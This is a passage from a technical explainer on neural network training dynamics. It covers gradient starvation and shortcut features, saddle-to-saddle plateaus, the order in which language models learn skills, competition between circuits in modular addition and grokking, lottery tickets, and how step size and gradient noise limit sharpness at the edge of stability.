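| Cross-entropy with a penalty on squared logits | 68.4% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on grey images | 73.0% |

The penalty stops the network from becoming extremely confident based on colour alone, but the network still uses colour. On coloured images without a digit, both the ordinary and the penalised network followed the colour and scored 9.4%. The penalised network was less confident, so the shape of a digit could outweigh the colour. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test images, so its score is higher than it would be in practice.

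The experiment doesn't isolate starvation, because colour also predicted the training labels better than shape did, so a network that relied on colour had a lower loss. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues that avoids this problem. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class always has a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck, so either half is enough for a perfect score. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle didn't change their predictions. The result was the same with larger networks, regularisation and ensembles.

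Low loss can't explain that outcome, since a network that used only the vehicles could fit the training data just as well. Both features are valid, and the network uses the one it learns faster. Researchers call such an easy feature a shortcut, especially when it stops working outside the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can predict every move by following the arrows. They argue that the problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess, since the book contains everything needed to learn it.

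Starvation can also be useful. If the fast feature works equally well on new data, the lack of a remaining error signal keeps the network from fitting weaker, accidental features. The amount of data also affects which features a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which a complicated rule is worth using only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the rule's own length. Their theory predicts that networks move from shortcuts to complex features as the dataset grows, and their experiments matched this prediction. When a shortcut makes occasional errors, the description needed to correct them grows with the dataset. A perfect shortcut, like the digit next to the vehicle, needs no corrections, so more data of the same kind shouldn't make networks use the vehicles instead.

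### Plateaus and sudden drops

The logistic equation also explains why the loss sometimes stays flat for a long time and then drops. If $a$ and $b$ are both exactly zero, their gradients are also zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them. This point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A network that starts with tiny weights begins close to the saddle and leaves it slowly. Once it has learned the strong pattern, it is close to a second saddle, where the weak pattern's weights are still almost zero.

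For the patterns with $s=3$ and $s=1$, half the summed squared error starts at 5, settles near 0.5 once the network has learned the strong pattern, and then goes to zero. When the learned strengths start at 0.001, the pause near 0.5 is short. When they start at 0.000001, the patterns reach half strength at times 2.5 and 6.9, and the pause becomes a clear plateau. Researchers use the term "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" for this movement from one saddle to the next.

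Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn it into a procedure that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in networks with two layers. They divide the hidden units, or neurons, into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. The procedure then alternates between two phases:

1. During a plateau, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the remaining error, and grows slowly. The neurons are too small to affect the error, so they don't affect one another. The phase ends when the first of them reaches a size of about 1.
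2. That neuron becomes active, and all the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new remaining error for the dormant neurons.

One test used addition on a clock face with 20 positions. The network had to output a fixed wave shape, shifted by the sum of two numbers. The shape was the sum of three cosine waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. By the formula, the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero. The estimated minimum wait for each wave depends on the inverse cube of its strength, so a wave half as strong can take eight times as long. Simulations of the procedure closely followed actual training.

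Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches gradient descent for only one type of network, a linear one in which each input has its own pair of weights. They acknowledge that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) covers more architectures. Any solution at which a small network stops learning also exists inside a larger network of the same kind, often as a saddle. A large network can therefore behave like a small one for a while, then bring another unit into use. Each such change adds a pattern in a linear network, and kinks to the function in a ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs. It adds a filter in a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and an attention head in a network built from self-attention,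 the operation that combines information from different words in a language model. Simple solutions come first here because they need fewer units, which is different from claiming that random networks favour simple functions.

The steps have two possible causes. In linear networks, they come from differences in the strength of patterns in the data. If all the patterns are equally strong, the network learns them together in a single drop. In simplified attention networks, the steps come from the starting weights, because the growth is faster than exponential. For example, if a unit of size $v$ grows at the rate $v^2$, one that starts at 0.002 reaches size 1 at time 499, when one that starts at 0.001 has only reached 0.002. Under exponential growth, the first would still be twice as large as the second. So a random difference at the start can determine which head learns a pattern, even where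 the data determine which pattern comes next. As the theory predicts, extra heads shortened the plateaus in simulations of attention, whereas extra width hardly affected linear networks.

Large random starting weights shorten or remove the plateaus. Zhang and colleagues say that networks with tanh units probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. Their result about smaller networks inside larger ones holds at any depth, but their analysis of the movement between saddles covers only two-layer networks and relies partly on heuristic arguments.

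Work on deeper networks has mostly dealt with the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that the best direction for leaving this saddle has one dominant pattern in the deeper layers. The strongest pattern in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as strong as any other, so at least twice as strong in layer 16. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth activation functions. Its length depends mainly on the number of early layers that start with small weights, and much less on total depth. Cutting those starting weights from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau roughly 1.5 times as long with two such layers, 10 times with three and 100 times with four.

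Rawal and DeWeese also found an exception to the idea of one feature per drop. If the network outputs a single number and the target combines several nonlinear features, the network learns those features together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the first saddle. When its weights are near zero, the network is almost linear, so the gradient reflects only the sum of the features' linear parts. Those parts can cancel, which makes the plateau longer even though each feature is strong by itself. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists as an open problem proving that saddle-to-saddle dynamics hold for all of training, especially in deeper networks.

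### The order in language models

Language models can learn in steps even though their loss curves are smooth for most of training, because many small drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss into separate curves for groups of similar text and found frequent sudden improvements within the groups.

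The order is stable across models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 saved training stages of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, built on three different architectures. The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the frequencies of words given the previous word, and then the frequencies of words given longer stretches of text. This is roughly what the linear theory suggests, since common words and word pairs are strong patterns. But nobody has measured the strengths of these patterns in a large model and used them to predict when the model learns each one.

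In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which models learn skills. They tested checkpoints saved during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multistep arithmetic late. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs, where 1 would mean an identical order. The agreement dropped substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

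They also tested whether models learn combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" and then "RUNNING", after the parts. In 54 of 76 cases the combined task emerged no earlier than either part, and in three cases it emerged before both. This is weaker evidence for a curriculum than it seems. A model that gets each part right 85% of the time, independently, gets the combination right only 72% of the time. It therefore passes an 80% threshold on the parts first, even if all three skills improve together.

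Changing the order of the training text has limited effects. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), sorting the text by the variety of its verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the largest model, which had 410 million parameters. The effects were mostly in a few grammatical skills. The choice of optimiser may matter more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most set-ups, but the order reversed when a common type of image network used Adam instead of SGD.

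Some features that a language model learns early weaken later in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared the internal features of a model at different stages of training. Detectors for particular words faded while detectors for general grammatical categories grew stronger, even after the model's accuracy had levelled off. Different growth rates can't explain the fading, because in the logistic equation a pattern that starts below its final strength never shrinks.

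## Competition between rival circuits in one network

To watch circuits compete, researchers need a task whose possible solutions they can list in advance. They often use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 59 positions, numbered 0 to 58, then 40 + 30 = 11, because the count returns to 0 after 58.

Networks can learn addition modulo 59 by placing the numbers around a circle. The number $t$ goes at the angle $2\pi kt/59$, where the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. When $k=1$, each number is 6.1 degrees further round than the last, so 40 is at 244 degrees and 30 is at 183. These angles add up to 427 degrees, which is the same direction as 67 degrees, the position of 11. When $k=2$, the numbers go round the circle twice, but adding angles still works. Frequencies $k$ and $59-k$ give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 29 different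 circles, and each could in principle solve the task alone.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early direct test of whether these circles compete. The small networks in the study represented each number as an embedding, a list of 128 values that started out random. A random embedding contains a faint version of every circle. The researchers used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each circle, which they called its signal. After training, usually only three to five circles remained, and the signals of the others had fallen almost to zero.

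### Which circles survive

The researchers trained networks many times from the same starting embedding, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training examples, and measured how often each circle survived. Across ten embeddings with 50 runs each, the correlation between survival rate and initial signal was 0.85. The researchers then strengthened or weakened a single circle before training. A circle much stronger than average survived almost every time, and a much weaker one rarely did, so the initial signal is a cause of survival.

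Circles whose signals held up best in the first few steps also survived more often. A classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change distinguished surviving circles from the others with 83.8% accuracy. But if four of the 29 circles survive, a rule that predicts failure for every circle is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence unless the two groups were of similar size.

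In a population, the initial signal would correspond to how common a type is at the start, although Ding and colleagues call it a measure of fitness. All the circles suit the task equally well, because multiplying every number on the clock face by the same constant turns one circle into another and leaves every sum correct. The circles differ only in their random starting strengths, apart from chance differences in which sums the training set contains.

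More circles survived when the researchers gave the network more room by increasing the embedding from 16 values to 128. Weight decay causes much of the removal. Without it, all the circles survived and the network failed on new sums. In the standard runs, the loss gradient on the embedding was close to zero after about 1,000 of the 30,000 steps, and from then on weight decay mostly determined how the signals changed.

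The researchers also tried to describe training with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. If $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y.$$

The products $xy$ represent encounters between the species. A version for 29 circles needs 464 coefficients per circle, one for each signal and each product of two signals. It fitted the measured growth rates closely, but its errors built up quickly when the researchers used it to simulate a whole run. A linear equation with 30 coefficients per circle followed training well. Some of its coefficients were positive, so a stronger signal in one circle was associated with faster growth in another.

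In the ecological model, every term in the prey equation contains $x$, so an extinct species stays extinct. But in the linear equation, other circles can bring back a circle whose signal is zero. This also happened in training when the researchers removed all but one circle from the starting embedding. The network revived others and ended up with four.

Circles also depend on one another. A network scores each answer by how close it lies to the combined angle. On the circle with $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour 0.994, so the two are hard to tell apart. On the circle with $k=12$, the same neighbour is 73 degrees away and scores only 0.29. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network couldn't do the task. With two circles, the loss was still high, and with three it was almost zero. But two were enough if training started from an embedding that contained only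 the two circles that would have ended up strongest.

### Why a small lead grows

Under the replicator equation, one type's head start over an equally fit type never grows. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a growth law under which such a head start does grow. They studied a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron's input weights and output weights both start as random mixtures of waves, one for each frequency.

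For a given neuron and frequency, let $\alpha$ be the size of the wave in the input weights and $\beta$ its size in the output weights. Each wave also has a phase, which is how far it is shifted sideways. The neuron contributes to the correct answer when the output phase is twice the input phase, and $D$ measures the gap between them. With $p$ positions on the clock face, the sizes and the gap change according to

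$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

While all the weights are tiny, the network gives every answer about the same probability, so no neuron changes the error that the others receive, and each learns independently. Waves of different frequencies are also orthogonal, so each frequency within a neuron has its own equations. A frequency with a gap of 60 degrees grows half as fast as an aligned one of the same size, and one with a gap of more than 90 degrees shrinks at first. Larger waves also grow faster and align sooner.

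For an aligned frequency whose input wave is $\sqrt2$ times as large as its output wave, the equations reduce to $d\beta/dt = 2p\beta^2$, the same faster-than-exponential growth as in the simplified attention networks. Suppose two such frequencies start at 0.0011 and 0.0010. When the first reaches 0.1, the second is still at 0.0099, so the first has gone from 10% larger to about ten times as large.

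He et al. prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest gap comes to dominate its neuron, with a probability that approaches 1 as the clock face gets larger. The proof assumes that neurons square their input and that training uses every possible sum. In experiments with random starting sizes, the winning frequency typically began with a large wave and a small gap. Networks with ordinary ReLU neurons also ended up with one frequency per neuron.

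At this stage the frequencies grow independently, although He and colleagues describe the process as competition. Deleting the leading frequency would not make the runner-up grow faster. A frequency that loses in one neuron can still survive elsewhere in the network, and with 23 positions and 512 neurons, all 11 frequencies won somewhere. This variety helps because errors that depend on one frequency cancel out across many. In the researchers' hand-built networks of 128 neurons, the loss was 1.64 with a single frequency and less than $10^{-14}$ with all 11. In Ding and colleagues' networks, however, all the circles share one embedding under strong weight decay, which probably explains why most of them disappear.

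### Lottery tickets

He and colleagues call their result a "lottery ticket mechanism", after a hypothesis that Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. They hypothesized that a large network contains a much smaller one that can match its performance when trained alone from the same starting weights. To find this "winning ticket", researchers train the large network, keep its most important weights, reset them to their starting values and train again without the others. On this view, large networks train well partly because they contain many smaller networks that could be winning tickets.

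Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, asked what a winning ticket preserves. Their networks learned logical rules of the form "answer yes if all four inputs in at least one group are on". In the trained networks, a neuron that contributes to a yes responds positively to all four inputs of a group. The researchers call such a pattern of signs a code, and neurons that contribute to a no have codes of their own. They compared networks of different widths:

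| Network | First-layer weights in use | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all weights | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 neurons, random half of the weights | 256 | 73.6% |
| 32 neurons, winning ticket | 256 | 76.7% |
| 32 neurons, all weights | 512 | 77.1% |

The winning tickets started closer to their final codes. Among the places where a code eventually formed, 69% had at most one wrong sign at the start, compared with 55% in the networks that kept a random half. Near-codes like these made up 37% of all places in both kinds of network, so the tickets differed in where their near-codes were.

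Many near-codes never became codes despite a good start, especially on neurons that already held several others. This is closer to ecological competition than the race He and colleagues describe, because whether a near-code becomes a code depends on its neighbours. In one run, a neuron would have ended up with four codes, but retraining left it with three and the fourth formed on another neuron. The same kinds of code often came back in different places after retraining, so a ticket doesn't preserve a fixed set of weights.

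The choice of which weights to keep comes from a trained network, so it already contains information about the task. In one run, removing three quarters of the untrained weights according to this choice gave an accuracy of 85.6% before any retraining. This does not show that training merely uncovered a finished circuit that was already there. Bebchuk and Shavit acknowledge that their networks are small, and compare their result to a cancer treatment that works in mice.

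### Grokking as a change of winner

A network can reach perfect accuracy on its training data, do badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly do well on both. Researchers call this grokking, and modular addition is the standard example. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to two circuits. One memorises the training sums and forms quickly. The other computes sums in general and forms slowly, but it is more "efficient", meaning it needs smaller parameters to produce the same logits.

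Once both circuits give the right answers on the training data, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller parameters to produce the same logit, because it acts much like a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. Suppose the memorising circuit needs parameters twice as large for the same logit, and the circuits must produce a total logit of 10, with $g$ coming from the generalising circuit and $m$ from the memorising one. If a circuit's output grows in proportion to its parameters, the penalty is $g^2 + 4m^2$, which is smallest at $g=8$ and $m=2$. If the output grows with the square of the parameters, as when two layers multiply each other, the penalty is $g+4m$, which is smallest at $g=10$ and $m=0$. Weight decay can therefore leave a mixture or remove the memorising circuit completely, and Varma and colleagues found both outcomes in a toy model.

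The circuits affect each other here, unlike the frequencies in He and colleagues' equations. They contribute to the same logits and so share an error signal, as in gradient starvation. As the generalising circuit gets stronger, less error remains to counteract weight decay on the memorising one.

Under the theory, the amount of data should also determine which circuit prevails. A memorising circuit needs larger parameters for every sum it stores, while a general one needs parameters of the same size however many sums there are. Below some critical dataset size, memorising should therefore require smaller parameters. Varma and colleagues tested this with small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to add on a clock face with 113 positions. They first trained a network on every possible sum, then continued on a small subset. Accuracy on the other sums collapsed only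 when the subset was small enough, an effect they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. They also looked for runs near the critical size that would settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least six of 200 clearly did, and one of these reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

Ungrokking is good evidence for selection in Sober's causal sense. The network already got every sum in the subset right, so the new training had no wrong answers to correct. Only the relative efficiency of the circuits had changed, and the dominant circuit changed as a result. This is stronger evidence than the circles, whose differences in strength arise by chance from the starting weights.

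Efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias toward small parameters.

He and colleagues tell a somewhat different story. They trained their network on three quarters of the sums for a clock face with 23 positions, and found three stages:

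1. The network memorised the training sums in about 2,200 steps. It already got about 70% of the test sums right, but only because it treats 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 alike, and it failed on sums that it hadn't seen in either order.
2. Until about step 10,000, the weights kept growing while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply.
3. With the training loss near zero, weight decay took over. The weights shrank, and accuracy slowly approached 100%.

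By the end of the first stage, one frequency was already emerging in each neuron, mixed with noise in the other frequencies that helped fit the training sums. On this account, the generalising pattern is already ahead before grokking begins, and weight decay then removes the noise, so there need not be a separate memorising circuit for it to displace. The two teams used different architectures, and each account may be right for its own network. Ungrokking seems easier to explain with two circuits, since the network goes back from generalising to memorising.

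### Rivals that help each other

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without changing any parameters. This ability, in-context learning, sometimes appears during training and later fades. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced this rise and fall in a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence contained two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third for the network to label. The third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two.

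Two strategies solve this task. In in-context learning, the network finds the matching character in the sequence and copies its label. The network can also remember from earlier training which label goes with the third character, and copy that label from the sequence. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence. A network using in-context learning gives the swapped label, while one using memory gives the original. In-context learning dominated at first. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and memory dominated after that.

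The rival circuits share the second layer, which copies a label from the sequence, but differ in the first. For in-context learning, the first layer connects each label to the character before it, and for the memory strategy it processes each item separately. The researchers took versions of the network saved at different points in training and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of training. This hardly changed the networks' behaviour, except in versions from the very start of training.

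The two strategies share a layer, which explains why the losing one, in-context learning, appears at all. When Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve, it made almost no progress for a long time, but it learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a fully trained network. Second layers from a network that had learned only the memory strategy also worked, if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into its training. The slower memory strategy helps to build a part that in-context learning needs, and later displaces in-context learning. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

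They captured it in a small mathematical model. Let $E_1$ be the error of the in-context circuit, which uses parts $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $E_2$ the error of the memory circuit, which uses $d$, $b$ and $c$. The loss is

$$L = (E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \lambda\,|a|^2|d|^2.$$

Training that improves $b$ and $c$ helps both circuits. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time, as when two strategies need the same first layer. A positive $\mu$ keeps the loss above zero if only the in-context circuit is perfect. If $\mu$ is positive and $d$ takes longer to learn, the in-context circuit forms first and then fades. If $\mu$ is zero, the faster circuit stays dominant permanently.

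This suggested that in-context learning would last if its disadvantage on the training data were removed. In the original data, the third character was usually a different drawing from its match. Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, which made the match easier to find, and in-context learning no longer faded. With the same change, it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

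### When the early leader keeps its place

In-context learning lost to a rival that eventually achieved a lower loss. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes a case in which speed can outweigh final quality. A transformer read long sequences built from ten symbols and predicted each next symbol. In each sequence, the probability of the next symbol depended only on the current one, according to one of $K$ fixed, randomly drawn tables. The network could memorise the tables and recognise which one was in use, or it could generalise by counting what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which also works for new tables.

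The network memorised with fewer than about 94 tables and learned to generalise with more. Near 94, the outcome depended on the random start. Of 64 runs with 94 tables, some soon developed the generalising circuit, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain the sharp switch by treating the prediction as a weighted average of the two circuits' predictions. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better, and each circuit's weight also scales the gradient it receives. If the memorising circuit has a weight of 0.9, the gradient to the generalising circuit is multiplied by 0.1. A circuit that predicts better early in training can therefore hold back one that would have become better later.

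Two experiments tested this by changing how fast each circuit learned. Slowing the generalising circuit's learning, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the number of tables at which generalisation took over. Speeding up memorisation, by telling the network which table was in use, raised that number about tenfold. The first experiment is more convincing because it changed only the speed of learning.

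A circuit that dominates early in training can later be displaced. With somewhat more than 94 tables, networks generalised first and memorised later, the opposite of grokking, because memorising gave a lower training loss. So competition between circuits doesn't inherently favour the more general one.

### How far the comparison with species goes

Of the processes inside a network, competition between circuits most resembles selection, because some circuits shrink when others succeed. But circuits lack heredity, and a circuit can return after its signal has reached zero.

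A circuit's fitness depends on the training method as well as the task. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add on a clock face with 31 positions, using Adam with weight decay. The network ended up using the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a hidden layer, and 84 were nearly unused. Most of this concentration happened after the network had memorised the training sums and before it generalised. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received one of the same size, the network used about 254 neurons for the same circular method. The training loss hardly changed, and accuracy on new sums fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

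Sager and colleagues conclude that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large compared with the forces that shrink it, such as weight decay. The 100 or so extra neurons could do useful work, but under the usual method they went unused because their gradients were too small. The smaller circuits later learned subtraction about twice as fast as the larger ones, largely by using the spare neurons, but the larger circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

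It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. Most of these experiments used networks with one or two layers and tasks whose solutions researchers already understood. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic models too, but point out that in those models many circuits each handle a small part of the job, such as spelling or grammar. No single circuit fits all the training data, so it is harder to define efficiency or to say which circuits are rivals.

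## Minima that the step size and gradient noise rule out

Gradient descent can move away from a solution that has zero loss. Whether it does depends on how steeply the loss rises around that solution. Suppose a parameter is a small distance $d$ from a minimum, a setting where the loss is lower than at the settings around it. Near the minimum the loss is roughly a parabola, $\tfrac12 c d^2$ above its lowest value, where the curvature $c$ is the rate at which the slope changes. The slope is $cd$, so a step of size $\eta$ moves the parameter back by $\eta c d$ and leaves it at

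$$d_{t+1} = (1-\eta c)\,d_t.$$

The distance shrinks only if $1-\eta c$ is between −1 and 1, which requires $c < 2/\eta$.

With a step size of 0.1, the limit on curvature is 20. Near a minimum with curvature 5, each step halves the parameter's distance from the minimum. Near a minimum with curvature 25, each step multiplies the parameter's displacement by −1.5, so it overshoots and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. A parameter that starts 0.001 from this minimum is more than 1 away after 18 steps. The two minima can have exactly the same loss. With a step size of 0.07, the multiplier at the sharper minimum would be −0.75, and the parameter would settle there.

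In a network with many parameters the curvature depends on the direction, and the condition must hold in all of them. The largest curvature, the sharpness, must therefore be below $2/\eta$. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, used this condition to explain which of the many settings with almost zero loss a training run can reach. They trained networks on 1,000 images with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, and measured the sharpness at the end:

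| Step size | Limit, $2/\eta$ | Sharpness, clothing images | Sharpness, aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | Training diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Training diverged |

Most of the networks ended just below the limit. Runs with larger steps found flatter minima, but runs with smaller steps didn't end up there. So a large step size excludes sharp minima but doesn't steer training toward the flattest ones, much as the holes in Sober's toy stop large balls but don't sort the small ones that fit through.

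The proofs that equate gradient descent with small mutations can't capture this mechanism, because they let the step size go to zero, which makes the limit $2/\eta$ infinite.

### The edge of stability

Training doesn't usually begin near the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that sharpness tends to rise during full-batch training, an effect they call progressive sharpening and could not explain. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

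With ordinary step sizes, the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$ long before such a peak. The networks then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss spiked, but training did not diverge as it would have if the loss were a parabola. The loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. To test what was holding the sharpness down, they trained a network with $2/\eta$ at 200 and, after 6,000 steps, cut the step size to raise it to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. Steps small enough to avoid the edge altogether make training slower, and in one comparison it took 3,700 of them instead of 1,000 larger ones.

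Sharpness doesn't always rise during training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same network with ten optimisers and step sizes from 0.0000001 to 1, and with some step sizes the sharpness ended below its starting value. After adjusting for how momentum enlarges steps, they found that the ten optimisers produced almost identical curves of loss and sharpness until they came close to the edge of stability.

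Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the network doesn't fly apart. A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a network's loss changes from place to place. Imagine a valley that gets narrower as its floor descends. Let $x$ be the distance from the middle of the valley, and let $s$ be both the position along the valley and the curvature of its walls at that position. The loss is

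$$L = \tfrac12 s x^2 - \alpha s,$$

where $\alpha$ is the downward slope of the floor. Gradient descent then gives a simple case of their equations:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta s)\,x_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac12 x_t^2\right).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, training goes through a cycle:

1. While $x$ is tiny, $s$ rises by 0.05 per step, because the narrow end of the valley is lower.
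2. Once $s$ passes 20, the network bounces between the walls in growing swings. At $s=21$, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.1.
3. When the swings exceed 1, $\tfrac12x^2$ is larger than $\alpha$ and $s$ falls. High on the walls, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so the gradient pushes the network back that way.
4. Once $s$ is below 20, the swings shrink. At $s=19$, the multiplier is −0.9. When they are small enough, $s$ starts to rise again.

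Damian and colleagues compare the cycle to the predator-prey equations, with sharpness as the prey and the oscillation as the predator. Over many cycles, training behaves almost as if it were minimising the loss while keeping sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. The loss continues to fall because the network keeps improving in all the other directions. Their analysis assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time.

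### What mini-batches change

With mini-batches, two minima of equal loss and equal sharpness can differ in stability. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two training examples and two minima, both with an average curvature of 2. At the first minimum, each example has a curvature of 2. At the second, one example has a curvature of 0.2 and the other 3.8. With a step size of 0.7, each step of full-batch gradient descent multiplies the displacement from either minimum by −0.4, so both are stable. SGD that draws one example at a time also multiplies it by −0.4 at the first minimum, but by either 0.86 or −1.66 at the second, depending on the example. One step with each example increases the distance from the second minimum by 43%, so SGD moves away from it.

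For small batches of $B$ examples, the spread in curvature across examples can be at most about $\sqrt{B}/\eta$. The researchers checked this on a network trained with full batches, a step size of 0.1 and data that included 200 randomly labelled images. The spread at its minimum was 51.7. The limit is 10 for batches of one, 20 for batches of four and 100 for batches of a hundred. When they switched to SGD, the network left its minimum with batches of one or four and stayed with batches of a hundred, as predicted.

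During SGD the ordinary sharpness levels off below $2/\eta$, and at lower values for smaller batches. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that a different quantity, which they call batch sharpness, settles at $2/\eta$. It measures the curvature of each mini-batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. They also distinguish two reasons why SGD oscillates. The first is gradient noise, which makes a network oscillate even in a flat region, where a larger step size only makes the oscillations bigger. The second applies once batch sharpness has reached $2/\eta$, when a larger step size makes the loss spike before the network settles somewhere flatter.

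Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, worked out how far below the limit the ordinary sharpness falls. In the valley, $s$ stays constant on average only if the average of $x^2$ is $2\alpha$. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in the gradient adds $\eta^2\sigma^2$ to $x^2$ at every step, so the multiplier must be slightly smaller than 1 in size to remove the same amount. This happens when $s$ is below $2/\eta$ by

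$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4\alpha}.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 20 in the example above, the sharpness settles at 19 instead of 20. Halving the batch size roughly doubles $\sigma^2$, which lowers the sharpness to about 18. The full formula also includes how strongly the oscillation reduces sharpness, and it agreed with measurements on several kinds of image classifier.

### Which examples gain at the edge

A limit on sharpness also affects which training examples a network learns. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 small images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. When the sharpness first reached the limit of 200, they split the run into two branches. One kept the same step size and stayed at the edge of stability. In the other,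 they halved the step size, which raised the limit to 400 and took the network off the edge until its sharpness rose to the new limit. They compared the branches at equal values of steps times step size, so that smaller steps alone would not put the second branch behind.

They tracked four groups of 50 images:

| Group | Images | Loss at the edge, compared with off it |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Typical of their class, correct label | Fell more slowly |
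| Boundary points | Surrounded by an even mix of cars and trucks, correct label in nearly all cases | Fell more slowly |
| Input-outliers | Shifted far away from the other class, correct label | Fell faster |
| Output-outliers | Typical of one class, label of the other | Fell faster |

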